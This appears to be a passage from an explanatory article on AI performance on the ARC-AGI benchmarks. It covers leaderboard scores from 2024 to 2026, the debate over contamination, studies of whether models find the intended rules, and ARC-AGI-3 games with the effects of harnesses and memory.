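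ARC-AGI-2 tasks are harder for people too. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly but needed 2.7 minutes on average for an ARC-AGI-2 task. Most of the new tasks combine several rules, but this alone can't easily explain the fall. If Cognizant's network had an independent 76% chance of getting each rule right, it would still solve 58% of two-rule puzzles, and its success rate would drop to about 17% only on puzzles with six or seven rules. The small networks probably either have not learned some of the rules or cannot combine rules they learned separately.

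They also need many examples. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) trained VARC and the Tiny Recursive Model on three examples from each of 1,600 new puzzles, then tested them on ten further grids per puzzle. VARC got 17.6% of the grids right and the Tiny Recursive Model 7.4%. With 24 examples per puzzle, VARC's score rose to 77.4%. The test was harsh because it allowed neither altered copies nor test-time training, but it suggests that VARC can learn many of these rules and mainly lacks the ability to learn them from three examples, which is the ability Chollet meant to measure.

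### Reasoning models

A reasoning model receives the grids as rows of digits, writes a chain of thought, and then writes its answer as more digits. In the small task from the previous section, the rule was to flip the grid and turn red cells blue. The model might first guess that red cells turn blue, apply this to the first example, and find the blue cells in the wrong corners. It might then try flipping the grid as well, confirm that this works on the other examples, and apply both steps to the new grid. Nothing outside the model runs the rule, so the model can make mistakes when checking the rule as well as when guessing it.

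*ARC Prize 2025* gives examples of this behaviour from chains of thought. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its current solution might not satisfy the puzzle's constraints, then re-examines the arrangement of boxes. The chains vary greatly in length. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

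Developers can add more rounds of checking with software that runs around the model, called a harness. The company Poetiq built one that has Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly. ARC Prize verified that this raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Johan Land's system, which holds one of the records below, also runs on top of commercial models.

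### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Both hidden sets are unpublished, but ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks to AI companies' servers to test commercial models. The private tasks stay on the contest's own machines. A dash means there is no score or cost to compare.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Task set | Verified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | The ARChitects | 53.5% | – | – | Private | Yes, contest result |
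| December 2024 | o3-preview (OpenAI), less computing | 76% | – | – | Semi-private | Tested by ARC Prize, "preview" |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, more computing | 88% | – | – | Semi-private | Tested by ARC Prize, "preview" |
| May 2025 | o3-mini (OpenAI) | – | 3% | – | Semi-private | Yes |
| October 2025 | Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% | – | Public | No |
| November 2025 | VARC | 54.5% | – | – | Public | No |
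| November 2025 | NVARC | – | 24.03% | $0.20 | Private | Yes, contest result |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | – | 54% | $31 | Semi-private | Yes |
| Early 2026 | Johan Land's system | – | 72.9% | – | Semi-private | Yes |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | – | 84.6% | – | Semi-private | Yes |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | – | $0.52 | Semi-private | Yes |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 92.5% | – | – | Unclear |
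| September 2026 | Cognizant's transformer | about 76% | about 17% | – | Public | No |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.0% | – | – | No, OpenAI's own figures |

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes "preview" results as unofficial and says they may come from incomplete testing. Even so, o3-preview was the turning point for ARC-AGI-1. A few months earlier, Greenblatt's system had solved only about half of the public tasks. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose from 3% to over 80% in about nine months, but not under contest conditions. The contest budget is $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, and Poetiq's harness would have cost more than 70 times that.

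The 2026 contest is the last to use ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, and offers a bonus prize for reaching 85% on the private tasks. The provisional score of 31.53% for NVARC combined with AlexNot is a modest gain on 2025 compared with commercial models' gains over the same period.

### Did the models train on ARC?

*PotARCin* cites reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, and says other leading models have probably had similar exposure. Training on these tasks is allowed, because Chollet published them so that solvers could learn the format and the core knowledge. But it makes a high score weaker evidence that a model can find an unfamiliar rule from three examples.

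The models' outputs also show signs of exposure to ARC. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. But the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code.

The usual reply to the charge of memorisation is that the official scores come from hidden tasks, so a model cannot simply recall the answers. This is a good reply, especially for the private set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that contest entries run without internet access on four modest processors, which prevents leaks but excludes the large commercial models. Every verified ARC-AGI-2 score above 24.03% in the table therefore comes from the semi-private set, where ARC Prize acknowledges some risk of leakage.

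Hidden tasks offer less protection if a model has been trained on enough similar public tasks to make the hidden ones familiar. *ARC Prize 2025* asserts that this is now happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose, but cannot quantify how much it raises scores.

The specialised networks roughly show how far ARC practice alone can take a system. Cognizant's transformer, trained only on ARC puzzles, reached about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and NVARC, with more than 100,000 extra puzzles, reached 24%. Familiarity with the format alone is therefore unlikely to explain scores above 80%. Broader knowledge and being able to check guesses probably help a lot, but the companies may also have trained on far more synthetic puzzles than NVARC did, which outsiders can't rule out without seeing the training data.

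Mondorf and colleagues wrote 1,600 new puzzles about the same concepts as the original ConceptARC, which has been online since 2023, and tested eight reasoning models with publicly available weights on both sets. The average score fell from 54.4% on the original puzzles to 31.2% on the new ones. Contamination could explain part of the drop, but some of the new puzzles may be harder. In the new counting tasks, for example, solvers usually have to draw the count as stripes on top of the input grid instead of as a separate bar. The models ranked similarly on both sets, so contamination is probably not the main reason some score higher than others.

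## Whether correct answers rest on human-like abstractions

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it, even when the puzzle is new to the model. Researchers have looked for the rule by changing details that should not matter, asking solvers to state it, having them use it in several ways, and examining the numbers inside a network.

### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

An early dispute over whether correct answers rest on human-like abstractions concerned the letter-string puzzles that Copycat worked on. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, solved such puzzles about as well as people. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data. They wrote variants less likely to be in that data, and GPT-3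 did worse on them.

One variant scrambles the alphabet so that it begins, for example, x, l, k, w, b, f. If xlk changes to xlw, then lkw should change to lkb, because b follows w in this alphabet. The relation is the same as in the ordinary puzzle, but remembering the usual alphabet doesn't help.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and three GPT models analogy problems that used ordinary, scrambled and symbol alphabets. They report in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that people did better on average than every model at every level of complexity. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives the averages as 75.3% for 136 people, 48.8% for GPT-3, 45.2% for GPT-4 and 35.0% for GPT-3.5. In number puzzles laid out in a square, moving the blank away from the bottom right corner hardly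 affected people but gave the models trouble, according to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025).

Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the scrambled puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved these puzzles at roughly the human level. This is a fairly good reply to the claim that GPT-4 could not recognize the analogy, since it had to identify the relation before it could write the code. But people solved the puzzles without code, so Lewis and Mitchell's point about robustness still holds for the models they tested.

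A newer test doesn't settle the matter. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used two small open models and the ordinary alphabet. After seeing two worked examples, both models solved most puzzles that change the last letter to a later one in the alphabet. Puzzles that change the first letter to an earlier one, as when bcd becomes acd, were harder. The model from Google's Gemma family always copied the unchanged third letter correctly but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time.

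### Asking solvers for their rule

ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023, groups its puzzles by the abstraction they are meant to test. It has ten easy puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, and Beger and colleagues count each grid as a task, for a total of 480. They asked three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for both an output grid and the rule in words. They compared the results with answers that people had given in Moskvichev's study.

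Given the grids as text, o3 got 77.1% right on its first attempt, slightly above the 73% that people scored from pictures. Gemini scored 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, though Claude would have scored 72.5% if the graders had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. Given pictures instead, all three models scored between 4% and 6%. Access to Python raised o3's score on pictures to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use computer-vision libraries, but hardly helped the other two.

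In one task, the grid contains several coloured shapes, and the top and bottom ones disappear. A person and Claude each wrote almost exactly that rule, which Beger and colleagues classed as intended. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This fits all the examples by coincidence, so they classed it as correct but unintended, although it gave the wrong output for the new grid. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest shapes, does not fit the examples, so it counts as incorrect.

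In the coloured-row puzzle, o3 gave the intended rule, while Claude and Gemini used rules much like the rarest-colour shortcut described earlier and still got full marks.

The next table covers correct grids only. The models worked from text at medium reasoning effort, with Python available.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
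| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because almost a fifth of people's rules were unclear or missing. Excluding those raises it to 9%. Counting them all as unintended or incorrect would raise it to 26%, close to o3's, though it seems unlikely that they all were. Moskvichev's team also collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong.

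Classifying the rules involves some judgement. When four annotators independently labelled a sample of 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average. The models' rules also varied between attempts. On a subset of grids that each model tried three times, its rules fell into the same category every time for only a little over half of the grids, although the overall share of rules in each category stayed stable.

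Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases, which makes the rules reasonable evidence of how a model produced its grids. But a model could produce a grid in one way and then describe a different rule that happens to match it. People can do this too, as the discussion of expert intuition suggested.

Another difficulty is that only the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that other researchers had used scores on the digit version to claim that models reason with human-like abstractions. This answers those researchers, but doesn't show that people and models would differ as much if both had the same input.

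### When an unintended rule is still a good one

A rule can be abstract and general without being the one the puzzle's designer intended. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini treated black cells as outside if they connected to the edge of the grid through other black cells. Beger and colleagues classed this rule as unintended because it relies on paths between neighbouring cells instead of recognising a container. But it is close to how a mathematician might define "outside", and it would still work if the container's size, shape or colour changed.

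Other unintended rules are much more fragile. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 relied on one colour having a higher number than another, so swapping the two colours would break its rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude picked the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. That works only when the bottom shape is the most hidden or the most sparsely drawn.

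Beger and colleagues describe these rules as different from the ones people use, not as wrong. So their 20.9% figure for o3 is good evidence that its rules are less human-like, but weaker evidence that they are less general. To measure generality, a tester would have to apply each stated rule to new grids where the coincidences no longer hold.

In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in public ARC puzzles with symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0, then tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Its score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% and 81% in two runs with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The rules had not changed, so some of GPT-5.2's skill depends on the usual encoding. It may have been using the numbers as shortcuts, or it may read grids of digits more reliably after much training on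 them. It still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so the encoding accounts for only part of its success.

With pictures, by contrast, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the tasks but drew only 29.2% of the grids correctly. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, and such visual errors affected 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

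Drawing the answer also causes errors when the puzzles are given as text. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a short row of cells, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. On puzzles that require removing stray marks and reproducing everything else, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%.

### Using the same rule in five ways

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argued in 2025 that an exam written for people is a fair test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do. A student who can solve one problem can usually solve closely related ones, so a teacher needs to set only a few. A model might solve the first problem but fail the related ones. They call this Potemkin understanding.

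*PotARCin* applies this idea to ARC. For each puzzle, a model sees the usual examples and takes five further tests. In the flip-and-recolour task used earlier, where red cells become blue, it would have to:

- define the rule by writing a Python program that works on many new grids;
- recognise the rule by judging whether each of five pairs of grids follows it, with all five judgements correct;
- exemplify the rule by inventing a new pair;
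- repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing too much of it;
- invert the rule by finding an input that would give a certain output.

Some of these problems have several right answers. The output 001 / 030 / 100 could come from the input 200 / 030 / 002, or from the same input with blue cells in place of the red ones. A checking program therefore applies the true rule to the input the model proposes and accepts it if the result is the right output.

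Beger, Yi and Mitchell ran five models on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, twice each. They also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, which they estimate are between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. In the table, "All five" means a model passed every test for the same puzzle.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, usual test | ARC-AGI-1, all five | Expected if the five were independent | P-ARC, usual test | P-ARC, all five |
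| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

On ARC-AGI-1, the rate of passing all five was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the rate of solving the puzzle in the usual way. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi had the lowest usual score but passed all five almost twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude.

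A model will usually pass five tests together less often than it passes any one of them. Gemini passed the separate tests 79%, 76%, 88%, 86% and 88% of the time. If the results were independent, it would have passed all five 40% of the time, the figure in the fourth column. It actually passed all five 58% of the time, because it tended to pass every test on easy puzzles and fail several on hard ones. So the low joint scores don't by themselves show that a model can use a rule in one way but not in another.

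To separate the two explanations, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had already passed all five tests. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given all five tests once each, and in 20.2% when given a single test five times. This gap of about five points nearly disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) without the test that asks for a new example. On this evidence, most of what the five tests expose in GPT-5.4 is unreliability. That unreliability still matters for competence, because when the researchers drew ten new versions of the tests for each puzzle, GPT-5.4 failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

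*PotARCin* also reports that when a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time on ARC-AGI-1. A correct program will rarely agree with a wrong answer, so the underlying failure rates are more informative. Across the five models, those that had written a correct program still failed to produce a valid new example 16% of the time, failed to invert the rule 10% of the time, and misjudged 7% of the pairs. Each test ran in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its program, whereas a person who had just written the rule down would remember it.

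The lack of a formal human baseline is a bigger problem. Many people who can solve ARC puzzles cannot write Python, so they would fail the first test however well they understood the rule. For P-ARC, the researchers showed each new puzzle to a few colleagues and kept it if at least one solved it, with several attempts allowed. This shows that people can solve the puzzles in the usual way, but not how many would pass all five tests.

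The recognition test can also penalise a reasonable answer. The models had the most trouble rejecting wrong pairs that contained mistakes made by people, and on P-ARC they accepted 47% to 71% of these. Such mistakes often come from a related but unintended reading of the puzzle, which a few examples may not rule out.

The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort to save money. Removing Claude's thinking budget cut its overall score on the five tests from 37.6% to 21.8%, so more effort would probably raise the scores in the table, though nobody has shown by how much. The study also leaves out newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra. The P-ARC scores of 1% to 8% suggest that these five models handle new rules poorly at low effort, but 100 attempts per model are too few to rank them.

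### Ten test grids for every rule

A simpler way to check a rule is to apply it to more grids. Mondorf and colleagues did this with ConceptARC-100, their collection of 1,600 new puzzles. Each puzzle comes from a program that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as "recolour whatever is inside the rectangle". Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. Beger and Yi worked on this study and the two above, so the three are not fully independent.

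The best model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

If every grid had an independent 63% chance of being right, Qwen would complete all ten on only about 1% of the puzzles. The real share is much higher, so Qwen does handle some rules consistently. Drawing errors cannot explain all its failures, though. A model that always applied the right rule and drew 87% of the grids correctly would complete all ten about a quarter of the time, but it would also get 87% of all grids right, well above Qwen's 63%. On many puzzles, Qwen probably applied a rule that worked for some grids and failed on others.

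Flawed puzzles are an unlikely explanation. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples. On 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each of the ten grids, though not always the same model.

Qwen scored highest on puzzles whose rule depended on position, with 83% on the centre and 73% on above and below. It scored lowest on puzzles that required comparing or counting objects, with 40% on order, 36% on same and different, and 33% on counting.

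### What the network groups together

Public weights let researchers examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers. At each layer, a language model represents its input as long lists of numbers. Mondorf and colleagues recorded one such list right after the model processed the third example. For each puzzle, they averaged the lists from eight different sets of examples to reduce the influence of details in particular grids.

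They then measured how similar the puzzles' lists were. If the lists reflect actions, the list for a puzzle that involves removing objects should usually be closer to the list for another removal puzzle than to the list for a recolouring puzzle. If the lists carry no information about actions, this should happen half the time.

In Qwen's early layers, puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. Grouping by action strengthened in later layers and peaked at 73.4%. At the same layer, grouping was 64.5% by ConceptARC's concepts, 62.5% by layout and 57.7% by how objects are selected. A puzzle that removes shapes inside a box would therefore tend to be closer to one that removes shapes above a line than to one that recolours shapes inside a box.

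Puzzles with the same action might also look alike, so the researchers compared only puzzles with the same kind of layout and similar visual features, such as grid size and the mix of colours. Under the strictest matching, the peak fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. Visual features alone reached about 60%. VARC, the small image network, grouped puzzles by action even more strongly, at 86.2%. One of its clusters contained puzzles that involve thickening an object's outline. Within that cluster, puzzles where the objects were inside a region were separate from those where they were outside.

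This is evidence of abstraction, since the network represents different-looking puzzles in a similar way when they require the same operation. The categories are less like the ones people chose for ConceptARC, although half of those are also actions, such as copying or counting. The grouping is also loose, since even at the peak, the puzzle with a different action was closer in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

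The researchers acknowledge that the finding is only correlational. A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the groups might play no part in producing the answer. They suggest moving the numbers for one puzzle towards another group and checking whether the model's output changes to match. If the model began to remove objects it would otherwise have recoloured, that would be much stronger evidence that it uses the groups. The 2026 letter-string study uses this kind of intervention, copying internal values between a puzzle that moves a letter forward and one that moves a letter back, then measuring how much the probabilities of the answer letters change.

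### What counts as an abstract reasoner

Some of these disagreements are about what should count as "abstract". Gaël Gendron and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models are not strong abstract reasoners, because they did badly on a range of pattern-finding tasks without further training. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, repeated the tests with a small Llama 2 model, which also did poorly. It solved 1% of its ARC tasks. On written puzzles about which objects turn on a light, it scored 26.4%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

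They then trained only the model's input layer, which converts each word or word fragment into numbers. The model did about as well as one with adapters throughout the network, and it answered the light puzzles almost perfectly. ARC remained difficult, which they attribute to the puzzles' complexity and their length as text.

Yun and colleagues conclude that the unchanged layers already contained useful mechanisms that could not work with the original input. They compare this to a database program, which most people would call abstract even though it cannot read data in another program's format. On this view, failing with scrambled alphabets or unusual symbols does not prove that a system lacks abstraction.

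The comparison is limited because training the input layer may add some task-specific processing as well as translating the format, as the researchers partly concede. In another of their experiments, training the input layer on one kind of visual pattern puzzle, written out as text, let the model learn harder kinds from as few as 80 examples. But this worked almost as well when they shuffled the answers to the first kind of puzzle, leaving no rule to learn. Most of the benefit apparently came from familiarity with the words in the puzzles, which counts against a generous reading of the results.

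Yun and colleagues also think that researchers should decide why they want to know. A developer who wants to reuse one model for many jobs cares whether it works on new tasks without extra training. Yun and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat to explain why that ability is a poor test of whether a system is like a person. With different attachments, the same simple mechanism could control a room's temperature, the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. It transfers easily because it is sensitive to so little. People are much more closely fitted to their surroundings and need time to adapt when those change.

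## Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC grid puzzles include examples of the rule, and the solver always knows that it has to produce one more grid. But in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player gets no examples, instructions or explanation of the goal. The prompt for a language model begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply.

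The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, which language models receive as text. A game can offer up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells, and nothing changes until the player acts. The first level is easy enough to win by luck. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers kept to core knowledge and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They publish only a four-character code for each game, because its name could reveal the goal.

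In the game cd82, for example, there is a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner. By pressing keys, a player can find out that one key turns the container and another dips it in paint. The player then needs a world model, an internal representation that predicts what an action will do. Here it would include that turning the container changes where the paint goes. The player also has to guess that the goal is to copy the pattern in the corner before they can plan a sequence of turns and dips.

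### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC Prize counts how many moves a player needs, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Reasoning between moves is free. The basic formula for a completed level is:

level score = (human moves ÷ machine moves)²

If the human figure is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human moves to model moves penalises solvers that try everything. A score of 1% can't occur on the official leaderboard, because ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of moves. A completed level therefore scores at least 4%, and an unfinished one scores zero.

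At launch, no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize has since raised that limit to 115%, so a model can partly make up for slow levels with fast ones, but a whole game still can't score more than 100%. The revised formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level to score 132%, not 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that plays three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that finishes the game but takes twice as many moves as a person on every level scores 25%. A model's benchmark score is the average of its scores on all games, not the percentage of games it solved.

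To set the human baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by their number of moves and takes the upper median, such as the third-best if five finished. The original rules were stricter. They used the second-best of the ten, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. In the revised report, the launch score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.50% instead of 0.25%.

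ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. This does not show that a typical person can finish them all. OpenAI has estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

### How the early models failed

All the leading models scored below 1% at launch. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded runs by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%), in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The team wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding assistants compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

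The most common error was to identify what a key did without working out how that effect mattered in the game. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped or poured paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container, dip it and copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

Both models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a falling-sand simulation or as Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours over a board, and it took another game for Breakout. It then wasted moves testing those games' rules. Under the structure-mapping theory described earlier, these are bad analogies because they are based on how things look rather than how they are related.

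The models often learned little from winning a level. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported the character it controlled, which was enough to win that level. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them. The same problem occurs when a model produces a correct grid using an unintended rule, except that here the next level exposed the mistake.

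Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory early and act on it, whereas GPT-5.5 generated more hypotheses, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any of them. In ar25, a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the reflection but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize doesn't say how many runs showed each error, so the study is more useful for describing the errors than for measuring how common they are. The standard test didn't reveal GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the team had to use separate runs that prompted the model to describe its thinking. More seriously, the harness may have caused some of GPT-5.5's indecision.

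### How much the model can remember

In July, OpenAI's developers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, even though it had helped with open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 screens fit in that space, and a single game can take hundreds of moves.

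The developers turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation, and compaction summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

News reports often compare the 38.3% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the effect because the 7.8% comes from a different set of games, the semi-private ones. The 38.3% also doesn't show that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, which had just scored 30.2% on the semi-private set. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but it used the same model and the same games in both of its tests, so the near-tripling of the score is good evidence that memory was limiting Sol's performance.

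ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. A team at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, Opus scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence in such a harness comes from the people who wrote it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied to OpenAI that harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark were off limits, but general settings available to every customer were fair. He accepted that this could make companies harder to compare.

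ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's memory features. For OpenAI's models, that means keeping the private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and compacting long conversations.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Games | Harness |
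| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Semi-private | Official |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Semi-private | Official |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Semi-private | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Public | Official, run by OpenAI |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public | OpenAI's, with both settings |
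| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private | Provider Adapter |

Alberto gave the figure for Opus 4.8 in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and thought Sol's 7.8% was remarkable for a language model but terrible by human standards.

The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggest that keeping its earlier thinking helps Astra more than thinking for longer before each move. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with no reasoning effort, well above its best Standard score of 62.7% at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Small differences between settings may not mean much, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. With the Standard harness, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning effort (35.2%) as with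 low effort (17.5%).

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison between the two models is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in about two months. For a comparison with people, the 99.9% seems more appropriate, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize responds that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve a game, and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes.

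With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer moves than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even after learning to finish the games. It now thinks the leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

### The shorthand in Astra's notes

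Astra's notes show some of this understanding. In the game s5i5, the player clicks controls to rotate, lengthen and shorten coloured mechanisms. In one note, Astra recorded the current level, how far the hub had turned and the length of each mechanism. In another it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the mechanisms with colour numbers 8 and 10 in a particular order. A third listed the coordinates of the cell to click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)".

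These notes are a small symbolic model of the game, written by a neural network. In the program-search systems described earlier, a person had to supply operations like "extend" and "retract" in advance, or a system such as DreamCoder had to build them up over many related tasks. Astra invented them during a single game. With the Standard harness, the notes are the only reasoning the model can carry from one move to the next, so it probably uses them to choose its moves rather than just adding them afterwards.

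ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. Another program checked the predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so these runs are weak evidence of how Astra compares with people.

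Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, felt vindicated. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he also writes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works, and that the key question is how robustly it can build such models.

### Better reasoning or more practice

ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to 30.2% to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan with less help. Opus 5 had also begun to put games into algebraic notation, including equations for reflections. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests it could also have come from training on similar games, with rewards for exploring and for recovering from mistakes, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public.

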